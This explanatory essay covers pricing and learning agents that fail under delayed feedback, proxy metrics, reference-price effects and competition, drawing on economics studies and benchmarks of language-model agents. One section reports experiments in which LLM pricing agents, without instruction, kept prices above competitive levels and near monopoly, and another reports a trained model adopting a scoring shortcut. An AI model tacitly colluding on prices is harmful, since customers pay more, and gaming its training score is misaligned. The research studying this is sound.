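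An agent can also credit everything correctly and still forget about corrections that have not yet taken effect. Suppose a shop has 60 units in stock and wants 100. Its usual deliveries replace what it sells, and extra orders take four weeks to arrive. If it orders the missing 40 every week until its stock recovers, it places four extra orders before the first arrives, and its stock peaks at 220. A price can overshoot in the same way. Management teachers have long used the Beer Distribution Game, which Sterman described in 1989, to show how delays make stock levels swing. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) uses a version of the game to test language-model agents.

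Partial results cause a different error, because in many records an outcome that hasn't arrived yet looks the same as one that never will. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) models this with an indicator that starts at zero and changes to one, after a random delay, only if the decision was a success. Since a zero can mean "no" or "not yet", the learner needs some knowledge of the usual delay to judge how strongly a zero suggests failure.

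When an agent sets prices, whether it overrates or underrates the newest one depends on what arrives late. Suppose 20% of customers on an old price leave over 12 weeks and 32% on a new price do, both at an even pace. Three weeks after the new price launches, 8% of its customers have left. An agent that compares 8% with 20% will think the new price is better, and if it makes another change every few weeks, its newest price will always look best. If the late event is good news, such as a renewal, the newest price will always look worst, and the agent will undo changes that work. Comparing both prices at the same age avoids the mistake, because only 5% of customers on the old price had left after three weeks.

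Incomplete data can still be very useful. In a simulated refund task, *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* (2026) compared a memory built from fixed starting estimates with one that also used whatever outcomes of random trials had arrived by a cutoff. When the starting estimates ranked the options wrongly, adding this feedback cut the weighted loss by 38.5%, even though only about half the outcomes had arrived. When the estimates were right, feedback raised the loss by 0.026 per case, compared with the reduction of 1.077 when they were wrong. Unlike the stuck seller's beliefs, the agent's did not determine which choices it learned about, because the trials were random.

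### When one mistake leads to the next

An agent can repeat an error or misread a result. A wrong decision can also take it into a situation it never learned to handle, where further errors are more likely.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed how small errors grow in systems that learn by copying an expert. Standard learning theory assumes that a system will meet the same kinds of situation in use as in training, but the system's own decisions influence what it meets next. An agent trained on a manager's records at prices between $18 and $25 may imitate the manager well in that range but have no example to follow at $33.

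Suppose such an agent has a 1% chance of a mistake each week while it is on familiar ground, and after its first mistake it gets every later week wrong. With a chance of error ε and a horizon of T weeks, a mistake in the first week spoils T weeks, one in the second week spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad weeks is then roughly

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

as long as εT is small, so it grows with the square of the horizon. An exact calculation gives 3.2 bad weeks in half a year and 11.7 in a full year. If mistakes did not carry over, the figures would be 0.26 and 0.52.

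Ross and Bagnell's bound describes a worst case, which requires both that a mistake lead somewhere unfamiliar and that the agent be unable to get back. If the error rate is 1% and each mistake spoils only three weeks, the agent has about 1.5 bad weeks a year, and the total grows in proportion to time. However, an agent can't correct a mistake it hasn't discovered. If discovery takes 12 weeks, the same error rate produces about five bad weeks a year. The delay thus sets a minimum recovery time, and when it is as long as the whole period, the total again grows quadratically.

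The bound also doesn't apply to an agent that trains on situations its own decisions create. Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several rounds, starting with the expert in control and gradually handing over to the learner. This method had stronger guarantees and improved play in a racing game and in Mario Bros. A pricing agent that learns from its own sales gets some of the same protection, but with a 12-week delay, its latest complete results describe the market it faced 12 weeks ago. If the agent has moved 27% since then, it is again deciding in a situation it has no results for.

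### Optimising an early number

An agent that optimises a proxy, such as this week's margin, gets feedback quickly. But the guarantees for delayed learning no longer apply, because they assume the agent eventually sees the outcome it is meant to optimise, and the proxy measures something else.

An early signal can help a great deal if its relation to the final result stays the same. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) cites a result by Esposito and colleagues for learners that see an intermediate signal before the final loss. The learners' regret grows as √((K + min(S, d))T), where S is the number of values the signal can take and d is the delay. If the pattern shop could sort new subscribers into three groups by how much they use the patterns, and each group had a fixed renewal rate, a 26-week delay would add about as much regret as a three-week delay. However, a price can change the relation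 between early use and renewal, for instance by attracting customers who sign up readily and seldom renew.

A field experiment shows how wrong an early measurement can be. Anderson and Simester (2010), in *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism*, followed more than 50,000 customers of a retailer for 28 months to find out how people react when they see a firm selling a product for less than they paid. Their earlier paper, *Long-Run Effects of Promotion Depth on New Versus Established Customers*, appears to describe the same experiment. The firm sent 56,466 existing customers one of two versions of a catalogue with 86 products. The same 36 products were on sale in both versions, at an average of 34% off in one and 62% off in the other. The firm assigned the versions at random and afterwards sent everyone the same catalogues.

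A weekly revenue score would have favoured the deep discounts. Of the customers who received them, 3.19% placed an order, against 2.02% of the others, and those who ordered bought more items each. Immediate revenue, calculated from the purchases and prices in the earlier paper, was $5.36 per customer mailed, 35% more than the $3.97 for the shallow discounts. A margin score would also have favoured the deep discounts if an average item cost the firm less than about $38 to supply. The buyers paid an average of $78.51 per item.

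Over the next 28 months, however, among customers who had previously paid full price, those who received the deep-discount version placed 14.8% fewer orders, according to accounts of the 2010 paper in Time and the jewellery trade magazine JCK. About 34% of them never ordered again, compared with 27.1% of those who saw the shallow discounts. The loss was greatest among the firm's most valuable customers, who had bought most recently and at the highest prices. Average revenue from them fell by more than $90. Anderson and Simester estimated the total lost profit at about $155,000.

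Tracking only the people who bought from the catalogue would not have measured this loss accurately. Buyers from the deep-discount version later spent $585 each, compared with $734 for the other buyers, but part of that gap existed before the test because the deep discounts attracted people who had placed fewer orders in the past. Almost 97% of the people sent the deep-discount version bought nothing from it. A weekly score would record zero for them under either version, even though seeing the lower prices was enough to reduce customers' later purchases.

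Anderson and Simester attribute the fall to anger at having paid more, and found a similar effect at a second firm, a clothing retailer, where orders fell by 4%. Time's writer suggested that some customers may instead take a discount as a sign of poor quality. The weekly score would be wrong under either explanation, but the remedies would differ. Anderson recommends private offers that leave out anyone who has just paid full price, but these would do little to ease doubts about quality.

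The proxy can favour the better option. Among first-time customers in the same firm's tests, deep discounts did better immediately and stayed ahead. In one test, the buyers they attracted went on to buy 1.33 items each, compared with 0.99 for the others. Early figures can also exaggerate harm, as they did at Xu's vending machines.

An agent working from weekly figures would have little chance of tracing the lost orders to their cause. The retailer's customers averaged about 48 weeks between purchases, so the fall in orders was spread thinly over many later catalogues. The agent would see somewhat weaker demand each week and could respond with another deep discount, which would again raise revenue at first. Simester advised waiting 12 months to see what a catalogue had done, according to Chief Marketer's *of price and men and women*, but conceded that "we're not that patient".

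## What happens when customers and competitors react?

An agent's decisions can change the market it is learning about. Customers get used to a low price and competitors respond to it, so demand differs from one decision to the next. A change can therefore bring a real gain at first but eventually leave the agent worse off.

### A series of cuts that all seem to pay

Customers often judge a price against their reference price, the price they have come to expect. Suppose a shop with no costs has weekly sales of

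100 − 10p + 10(r − p),

where p is its price in dollars and r is the reference price. The last term adds ten sales for every dollar by which the price is below what customers expect, and removes ten for every dollar above. The reference price slowly follows the actual price.

The shop starts at $5, the price its customers expect (the reference price, r), and makes $250 a week from 50 sales. Its agent has the formula and the current reference price, but treats the reference price as fixed. The best price would then be 2.5 + r/4, or $3.75. The agent cuts the price to $3.75 and revenue rises to $281. Over the following weeks customers come to expect $3.75, the shop stops looking cheap, and revenue falls to $234. The agent then calculates a new best price of $3.44 and cuts again, and revenue rises slightly.

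| Price cut | Revenue before | Revenue just after | Revenue once customers expect the new price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 to $3.75 | $250.0 | $281.3 | $234.4 |
| $3.75 to $3.44 | $234.4 | $236.3 | $225.6 |
| $3.44 to $3.36 | $225.6 | $225.7 | $223.1 |

The price ends near $3.33, with weekly revenue of $222. Every cut raised revenue when the agent made it, but revenue is now 11% lower than at the start. All the losses came between cuts, while the price did not change, so an agent that compares the week before each change with the week after will not attribute them to its price cuts. Customers benefit from the mistake, since they now buy 67 units a week instead of 50 and pay a third less for each.

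Before the agent changed the price, the shop was already charging $5, the best price in the long run. Once customers expect whatever the shop charges, r equals p and revenue is p(100 − 10p), which peaks at $5.

The stuck seller could have found its error by trying another price, but here a short trial would make the wrong price look better. If the agent goes back to $5 while customers expect $3.33, weekly revenue drops to $167. Suppose the price customers expect then closes a fifth of the remaining gap each week. It takes until the sixth week for weekly revenue to pass the $222 earned at $3.33, and until week 15 for the shop to recover its earlier losses. An agent that tested $5 for only four weeks would therefore reject it, even though it is the best price.

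Xu's vending-machine customers, who bought less after a price rise and then came back, behaved roughly as this example assumes. But a fixed price isn't always the right comparison. *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Long-term Reference Effects* (2024) considers customers who expect the average of all past prices. If they mind an increase more than they like a discount, and they start out expecting the highest price, the seller does best by lowering its prices over time. A falling price therefore doesn't prove that the shop has made a mistake.

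*Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning and Reference Effects* describes a pricing policy for a seller that knows neither its demand curve nor the reference price. The policy changes the price very slowly to control the reference price while it gathers sales data. In the long run, the revenue it loses compared with a fully informed seller grows at the slowest possible rate.

### Stable is not the same as best

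*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave a general theory of decisions that change the data used to judge them. In one of its examples, a bank predicts a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When data shift like this, firms usually retrain their models on recent records. The paper treats retraining as a loop in which the firm chooses the best decision for the data that its previous decision produced, puts it into use, collects new data and repeats.

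They distinguish two kinds of solution:

- A stable point is the best decision for the data that it produces itself, so retraining leaves it unchanged.
- An optimal point gives the best result of all possible decisions once the data have responded.

The shop's optimal price of $5 isn't stable, because at $5 an agent that takes the reference price as given will always expect a price cut to raise profit. The stable price is $3.33.

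Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for well-behaved losses, retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data move when the decision moves by one unit. For the shop it is 1, because a one-dollar change in price eventually moves the reference price by one dollar. The loss is negative revenue. Its slope changes by γ = 40 when the price moves by a dollar, and by β = 10 when the reference price does. After each round of retraining, the distance to the stable point is at most εβ/γ times what it was before. For the shop, exactly a quarter of the distance remains after each round, so it shrinks from $1.67 to $0.42 and then to $0.10.

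If the data respond too sharply to a model's predictions, retraining may never settle. For example, if drivers avoid any road forecast to be busy, a forecaster that always repeats yesterday's traffic will alternate between "busy" and "clear" for ever.

Retraining can converge on a poor decision. If the shop's customers reacted four times as strongly to the reference price, with 40 in the formula instead of 10, retraining would still converge, but at a price of $1.67, where revenue is $139, or 44% below the best. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that much of the research in this field has focused on when algorithms reach a stable point. In this example, the shop's owner would do better to avoid the stable point.

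Perdomo and colleagues also showed that stable and optimal points cannot be far apart if the loss is sufficiently curved and not too sensitive to the data. For the shop, with prices capped at $5, their theorem guarantees a gap of at most $2.50. The true gap is $1.67, so the guarantee holds but is too loose to be much use.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that a stable point can even be the worst decision available. In a business version of the paper's example, a firm chooses a level of service x between 0 and 10. Customer loyalty z settles at 0.75x, and profit is xz − x²/2. At a service level of 10, loyalty is 7.5 and profit is 25. An agent that treats loyalty as fixed calculates that profit is highest when service equals current loyalty, so it cuts service to 7.5 and profit rises to 28. Loyalty then falls to 5.6 and profit to 14. The agent keeps cutting,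 with a gain at first each time, until service, loyalty and profit are all close to zero, an outcome that, unlike the shop's low prices, benefits nobody.

Miller and colleagues recommend two stages instead of repeated retraining. The firm first estimates how its decisions change its data, then optimises with that effect included. The shop could hold each of a few prices until customers had adjusted, estimate the lasting demand curve and choose $5. This takes months, but the search is easy because revenue after customers have adjusted has only one peak.

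In other problems, the final result may have several peaks, even if the agent sees a single peak at every step. Some methods instead estimate how the final result changes with the decision and move in the direction that improves it. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022) points out that a proof for one such method assumes a single peak, which is hard to verify, and cites a later method that works without this assumption. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists separate methods for data that, like the shop's, settle only some time after a decision.

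### When sellers run their tests together

Competitors' reactions can mislead even an agent that experiments properly. Suppose two shops sell similar products at no cost, and each has weekly sales of

96 − 10 × (own price) + 4 × (rival's price).

If each shop sets the best price given the other's, both charge $6 and make $360 each. This is the Nash equilibrium, or competitive level, at which neither shop can gain by changing its price alone. If one person owned both shops, they would charge $8 and make $384 from each.

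Suppose each of two shops tests prices slightly above and below its current one, but doesn't record its rival's price. If only one shop raises its price by a dollar, it loses ten sales. But if both happen to raise their prices in the same weeks, each loses ten sales and gains four from its rival, for a net loss of six. Each shop then underestimates how sensitive its customers are to price. If it makes 60 sales at $6 and expects to lose six for each extra dollar, it calculates that its best price is $8. Both shops raise their prices to $8, and further tests give the same estimate.

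In *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, Light and Wang (2026) worked out where prices settle in markets like this. In their model, any number of sellers repeatedly test prices, fit a straight line to their sales and move towards the best price on that line. The title refers to an old idea in economics that sellers set prices by guessing how their rivals' prices will move with their own. The sellers in the model make no such guess, but the error in their estimates has the same effect.

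When each shop tests a high and a low price, the size of the implied guess is the difference between two probabilities. The first is the chance that the rival charges its high price when the seller charges its high price, and the second is the chance that the rival charges its high price when the seller charges its low price. The difference is one if the shops always charge their high prices at the same time, and zero if they test independently. In the example, the estimated loss of sales per dollar is ten minus four times this difference.

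| How the two shops' tests line up | Estimated sales lost per $1 | Price both reach | Weekly revenue each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opposite | 14 | $4.80 | $323 |
| Independent | 10 | $6.00 | $360 |
| Same in three weeks out of four | 8 | $6.86 | $376 |
| Always together | 6 | $8.00 | $384 |

Sellers' tests can coincide even if they haven't agreed on a schedule. Light and Wang note that Amazon limits how often software can send it requests, which encourages sellers to change prices in batches, often at the same times. Sellers who use the same repricing service may also change prices together, and holiday sales affect all sellers at once.

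The bias disappears if every seller includes all its rivals' prices in its model, or if the tests run by the rivals it leaves out are uncorrelated with the price changes it includes. Light and Wang proved that prices converge to the Nash equilibrium under either condition, provided that demand is close enough to linear and depends more on a seller's own price than on its rivals'.

Tracking only some rivals doesn't always bring prices closer to the competitive level. Suppose several small sellers track one large seller's price but not each other's, and all the sellers' test prices tend to rise and fall together. Once a small seller has allowed for the large seller's price, the remaining changes in the small sellers' prices can run in opposite directions. The small sellers then overestimate how sensitive their customers are to price, and can end up charging less than the competitive level.

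The two shops earn more when both charge $8, even though each would do better by charging less while its rival stayed at $8. A shop that knew its true demand would then charge $6.40 and make $410. If both shops corrected their estimates, they would return to $6 and each make $24 a week less than at $8. Either shop could lead both to correct their estimates by choosing its test weeks at random, since that removes the correlation from both shops' data. Neither has a financial reason to do so if it expects its rival to learn as well.

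The customers do have a reason to want it. Their benefit is the value they place on what they buy, minus what they pay. At a price of $8 instead of $6, the two shops together make $48 more a week and their customers lose $216 of benefit.

### German petrol stations

Sellers may also keep prices high because they expect retaliation, even when their estimates are correct. If one of the two shops cuts its price from $8 to $6.40, it makes about $26 more a week until its rival reacts. If both then return to $6, it makes $24 a week less than before the cut. The shop gains $256 if its rival takes ten weeks to react, but only $26 if the rival reacts within a week, and two weeks of lower revenue more than cancel that smaller gain. Software that constantly monitors rivals can therefore make price cuts less attractive.

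Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for such an effect in Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations adopted it, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in how a station set its prices, such as more changes per day or faster reactions to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test.

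Because stations that adopt may differ from the rest in other ways, the researchers estimated the effect from the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, which they took as a sign of whether its headquarters was encouraging the software. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in a summary with the same title that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where every station adopted, compared with markets where none did. Assad and colleagues found no increase where only some of the stations adopted, and none for stations without a local competitor.

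Better forecasting of demand should have helped stations without competitors too, so these results point to weaker competition. Once every station in a market had adopted, a station also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a rise. When rivals match a cut immediately, a station has little to gain from making one.

The study doesn't show how the software came to behave this way. Stations in the same market may have used the same program, which could have coordinated their prices, or different programs that each learned to match rivals' price cuts. Clark and Ershov say that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software firms or petrol brands. They add that most countries' current competition laws don't forbid a firm from adopting such software on its own. The higher margins were a success for the stations, but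 drivers paid for them.

### Language-model sellers

Experiments with language models can vary one feature of a market at a time. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeats an influential experiment by Fish and colleagues in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profit, and could write notes to itself for the next round. The agents couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

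Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. Both prompts told the agents to maximise long-run profit. One added a warning against undermining profitability, and the other pointed out that a seller can sell more by undercutting its competitor. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, and in many runs with the warning, profits were close to monopoly level.

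The researchers tested whether trying to avoid a price war was part of the cause by restarting some runs from an earlier point and replacing an agent's notes with text about avoiding one. The agent then set higher prices than it had in the original run.

Garra's agents, which ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, set lower prices. Under the prompt that stressed profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive level, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. Under the prompt that mentioned undercutting, 29% of runs ended above the competitive level, and the average price was below that level. The prompt's wording affected prices in both experiments, but how far they rose also depended on the model.

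In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when sellers differ, as they usually do in practice. Most of their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1. They made agents patient or short-sighted by prompting them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods. Some markets included a seller that used Q-learning, an older method that estimates the long-run value of each price by trial and error.

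| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning seller that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning seller that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
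| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

High prices thus depended on sellers having similar aims and similar information. Retaliation does little to deter a short-sighted agent, and an agent with little data on its rival's past prices cannot reliably tell when to retaliate. A difference in model size didn't help customers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

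The number of sellers also affected prices, but adding sellers did not always lower them, since three agents charged more than two did. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that most research on pricing algorithms covers markets with only two sellers, while theory and laboratory experiments suggest that high prices are harder to sustain with more sellers. Two-seller experiments may therefore overstate the risk of high prices in markets with many sellers.

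Whether two identical models keep prices high can depend on how their owners use them. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets where sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest seller gets every customer, which normally drives prices down close to cost. Of 28 pairings of standard learning algorithms, 25 ended with prices near the competitive level after ten million rounds.

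Language models kept prices high when they chose a price every round after seeing both sellers' prices from recent rounds. Other language-model agents received only a summary of their own results every 25 rounds and replied with probabilities from which a program drew the prices. Their prices moved towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examines only the model and its prompt could miss what decides the outcome.

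When agents with different set-ups competed, one sometimes held a high price while the other learned to charge slightly less and took the customers. The high-priced agent then briefly cut its price to make some sales before raising it again. This could keep both sellers' prices above cost, so customers paid more. But the seller that kept its price high also lost sales to its rival for long periods, so its owner could have grounds for complaint as well.

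Garra also tested three ways to bring prices down. A warning in the prompt reduced high prices but didn't eliminate them. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, even under the prompt that stressed profitability. Adding a third seller that set its prices at random had the strongest effect. The agents then charged less than the competitive level under both prompts, which benefited customers but hurt the agents' owners.

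## Do language-model agents get stuck in these ways?

Unlike the sellers in the theorems, language models don't update their beliefs by exact rules, and their training data include plenty of economics, so only experiments can show whether they get stuck too. The tasks in the experiments so far range from choosing among five options to running an online business for a simulated year.

### Simple choice tests

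The simplest test is a bandit problem, in which a model chooses repeatedly from a few options with unknown average payoffs and sees the result of each choice immediately. Researchers can't tell from the model's average payoff whether it gave up on the best option, so they also count suffix failures. A run has a suffix failure at round t if the agent never chooses the best option from round t to the end. The greedy learner that dropped the better of two offers after one customer turned it down had a suffix failure.

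In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure to examine how training changes a small language model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Each round, the model received the number of tries and the average payoff so far for each of five options, reasoned in writing and chose one. The researchers trained one version on worked examples of UCB, a standard exploration algorithm. They trained three others by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training strengthens those that score well. The score was the payoff itself for one version, how close the chosen option came to the best one for another, and whether the choice matched UCB's for the third. They then tested each version in 64 runs of 300 rounds.

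| Agent | Average payoff | Rounds on the best option | Runs that never chose it again after round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63% | 0 of 64 |
| Scored on payoffs | 1.01 | 80% | 3 |
| Scored on closeness to the best option | 1.01 | 81% | 4 |
| Trained on UCB examples | 1.05 | 81% | 4 |
| Scored on matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 6 |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 81% | 3 |
| Always choosing the current leader | 1.01 | 72% | 16 |

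All four kinds of training raised the average payoff and so lowered regret, but they also introduced suffix failures. There were few of these failures, and UCB also failed in three runs. However, the trained version that chose the best option most often overall also abandoned it in the most runs, and its written reasoning suggests why.

UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average payoff and chooses the option with the highest total. The bonus is

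C × √(ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried that option, and C sets the strength of the bonus. Because ln t keeps growing, the bonus on a neglected option rises until UCB tries it again. With C = 1, an option tried twice has a bonus of 1.07 in round 10 and 1.69 in round 300. In 98% of its written reasoning, the trained model used ln(n + 1) in place of ln t. Its bonus for the same option is 0.74 in every round, so an option that starts badly may never get another try. Chen and colleagues suggest that the scoring encouraged this. Late in a run UCB mostly chooses the current leader, so a model can score well by doing the same.

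Regret can fall while failures rise because the early leader is usually the best option, and an agent that stops checking the others avoids the losses from trying worse ones. In the few runs where the leader is wrong, the agent loses a little in every round until the end. Stopping may still be worthwhile over 300 rounds, but the losses in those runs grow if a firm leaves the agent in charge for years.

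Training sometimes reduces failures. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter version of the same model had suffix failures in eight of 64 runs. Training that scored it on payoffs cut this to five, and scoring it on closeness to the best option cut it to one, though both trained versions still chose the best option in fewer than 60% of rounds. Scoring it on matching UCB raised the number to 11.

Some models get stuck without any such training. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested Llama-3.1 8B, a model from 2024, in 20 runs of 500 rounds. At ordinary levels of output randomness, 85–90% of runs were suffix failures, in which the model never chose the best option in the second half of the run. The rate was about 1% for UCB and 47% for a simple greedy rule. At the two lowest levels, the model had suffix failures in 90% of runs and chose the best option in 10% of all rounds,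 as expected if it picked one option at the start of each run and never tried another. Much higher randomness removed the suffix failures, but regret was still about twice UCB's.

Prompts can help agents explore, but not reliably. Gurjar and colleagues cite earlier work in which only one of 32 prompt designs led to robust exploration. That design used GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning and a summary of past results.

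### Customers whose tastes change

*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven larger and newer models on a harder problem. In its simulated market, Bazaar, a language-model seller competes with three simple programs for 24 customers. In each of about 80 rounds, the model offers every customer a product and a price. The product has three features, A, B and C, each at a level from 0 to 4, and higher levels cost more to make. Each customer accepts the offer that is worth the most to them after subtracting the price. The winning offers are the model's only information about the customers, so it has to infer from them what customers value.

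Each rival program can supply one feature cheaply. It raises its price to a customer after a win and lowers it after a loss. Customers' tastes stay the same for the first 30 rounds. At some point between rounds 31 and 40, without warning to the model, half of the customers swap how much they care about two of the features, so someone who cared a lot about A and little about B now cares a lot about B and little about A.

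Ahmed and colleagues compared each model's profit with a hindsight optimum, the profit that model would have earned with complete information about every customer's tastes by charging the highest price that still beat the rivals' actual offers.

| Model | Profit | Share of hindsight optimum | Missed by charging too little | Missed by losing customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest effort | $2,976 | 32% | $3,628 | $2,678 |
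| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2,614 | 31% | $4,264 | $1,565 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | $1,936 | 23% | $5,058 | $1,570 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, default | $1,001 | 10% | $3,945 | $5,197 |
| GPT-5.4, no extended reasoning | $266 | 3% | $3,054 | $7,703 |

Even the best model earned less than a third of the optimum. No seller could have earned all of it, because finding out what customers want takes some failed offers. Two bandit algorithms given the same task are a fairer comparison. Thompson sampling, which favours each option according to its estimated chance of being the best, earned $1,426. EXP4, which has guarantees for changing conditions, earned $1,023. At their default settings, six of the eleven language models earned less than Thompson sampling, even though they could see the winning offers, whereas the algorithm used only whether it had won or lost.

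Without extra reasoning, GPT-5.4 lost most of its potential profit by losing customers to rivals. When it reasoned more, it won far more customers but charged them too little. Underpricing is hard to correct because a seller that wins a customer doesn't find out how much more that customer would have paid, whereas a seller that loses one sees the offer that beat it. The winning seller's sales seem to show that its price is right, as the stuck seller's did.

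The models also differed in how well they coped with the change in tastes. Ahmed and colleagues compared each model's win rate among the affected customers in the last ten rounds with its peak before the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished 3 percentage points higher and Claude Opus 4.6 finished 12 points lower. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had improved fastest in the first 30 rounds, by 46 and 40 points, but each finished 19 points below its peak, the worst result among the seven models reported. Two models are weak evidence that learning quickly generally conflicts with revising later. The best language models recovered in roughly 5 to 15 rounds, while Thompson sampling needed about 30.

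Ahmed and colleagues link Gemini's quick recovery to how it kept notes. By round 30, its strategy notes were typically about 325 characters long and dealt mainly with what to try next with the customers it was losing. Opus 4.6 kept a list of its offers to every customer, with an instruction at the top not to change anything. Yet Opus 4.6 earned the most, so an agent can profit from settling early if enough of its market stays the same.

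### "Permanently locked-in"

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed stuck on its offer to one of these customers, Target 11, even though evidence against the offer arrived every round. By round 30 it was selling this customer a product with A at level 4, B at 0 and C at 3, for $85. It called the offer its "permanently locked-in optimal strategy". In round 35 the customer's preferences for A and B swapped, and the offer lost. After 29 wins in a row, Sonnet treated the loss as an anomaly and cut the price by $1.

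After five losses, the agent concluded that its rivals had lower base costs, although every seller's was $70. It went back to the old product at the lowest price it could charge and won none of the 35 rounds counted after the change.

A price cut was unlikely to work because the product cost $83.50 to make. Swapping the levels of A and B would have given the customer a product worth exactly as much as the old one had been, at the same cost.

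Sonnet's offer was poor even before tastes changed. In a run with the same settings, Claude Opus 4.6's notes after round 30 list an offer to Target 11 of a product with all three features at level 3, for $94. That product also cost $83.50, so the profit was $10.50, seven times Sonnet's $1.50. Sonnet's winning streak confirmed that the customer would accept its offer, but gave no information about products Sonnet hadn't tried, including this one.

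GPT-5.3 got stuck in another way. In five runs, after one customer's tastes changed, it kept offering products with a single feature, varying only which one, and never tried the best product, which combined all three. Ahmed and colleagues report that models generally noticed their losses within a few rounds of the change. Those that failed to recover settled on one new explanation and tried only offers that fitted it.

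### A year of trading

Sellers in Bazaar find out immediately whether each offer won, but agents in *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) get some results late. An agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four online shops for a simulated year, using product and supplier data based on Alibaba's shopping platforms. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices, ships orders and deals with returns. Customers' payments become available nine days after the agent ships their orders, and returns also take days to arrive.

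Fan and colleagues ran each of 18 models five times. Average final assets ranged from about ¥1,100 for Qwen3.5-Plus to ¥1,431,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. Final assets depend on many skills, so the researchers also measured whether the agents got better at bargaining during the year.

Each supplier has a hidden minimum price for each item, and the agent can compare its offers with a public market price. The agent's surplus is the share of the gap between these two prices that it captures. For one item, the market price was ¥199.75, the hidden minimum was ¥101.27 and the supplier's opening quote was ¥149.81. An agent that accepted the quote without bargaining would capture 51% of the gap. The models' average surplus ranged from 60% to 81%.

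Of the 18 models, 16 captured less surplus in the second half of the year than in the first. An agent that learned from its deals should have done better over time, because an honest supplier's minimum price for an item stays the same all year and every completed deal shows the agent a price the supplier will accept.

Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern when agents reordered an item from the same honest supplier. They compared each repeat price with the lowest the agent had already obtained. An agent that pays ¥110, ¥120 and then ¥130 overpays on both repeat orders, while one that pays the same prices in reverse order never does. The researchers then divided each agent's average overpayment by the amount expected if its own prices had come in random order. A score below 1 suggests that the agent used its earlier deals to get better prices, and a score above 1 suggests that its prices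 got worse.

| Model | Average final assets | Repeat-order score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | 1.22 |
| Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | 1.57 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | ¥416,000 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | ¥190,000 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | ¥1,100 | 1.86 |

Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored below 1. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview comes from the Alibaba team that built the test. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most money despite scoring 1.22, so an agent can fail to learn from its past prices and still run a profitable business.

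### Forgetting and anchoring

One possible cause is lost context. A language model can work only with the text it is given, which this test limited to 128,000 tokens, or pieces of words. When the record reached 120,000 tokens, the software deleted the oldest exchanges until it had freed about half the space. Over a year, GPT-5.5 lost the equivalent of 28 full records. A price agreed in March could be deleted by summer unless the agent had saved it in a separate store of up to 20 notes. The models had information about the deletions but seldom used the notes. Notes accounted for 2.1% of their actions, and Qwen3.5-Plus never wrote one.

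An agent that has lost its old prices starts each negotiation without knowing what it achieved before. However, if it forgot to the same extent all year, its prices would be in roughly random order, with a score near 1. Its prices would get worse if it bargained well while it could still see its first deals and less well after the software deleted them.

Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to judge later prices by an early one. An agent that treats its first price as normal may accept a similar price on the next order, even if it has since paid less. Saving more prices would help an agent that forgets them, but it might not help an anchored agent, which could save the wrong price and keep returning to it.

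Fan and colleagues note that their test can't separate the possible causes of the falling surplus. A model's internal parameters stay fixed during a run, so it can improve only by reasoning about the records it still has. The suppliers' opening quotes varied from order to order but weren't in the saved data, which makes it harder to tell how much of a price rise the agent caused.

Many agents experimented little in selling. Nine of the 18 models averaged fewer than three rounds of price changes a year, even though demand shifted with the seasons, promotions and the shops' reputations.

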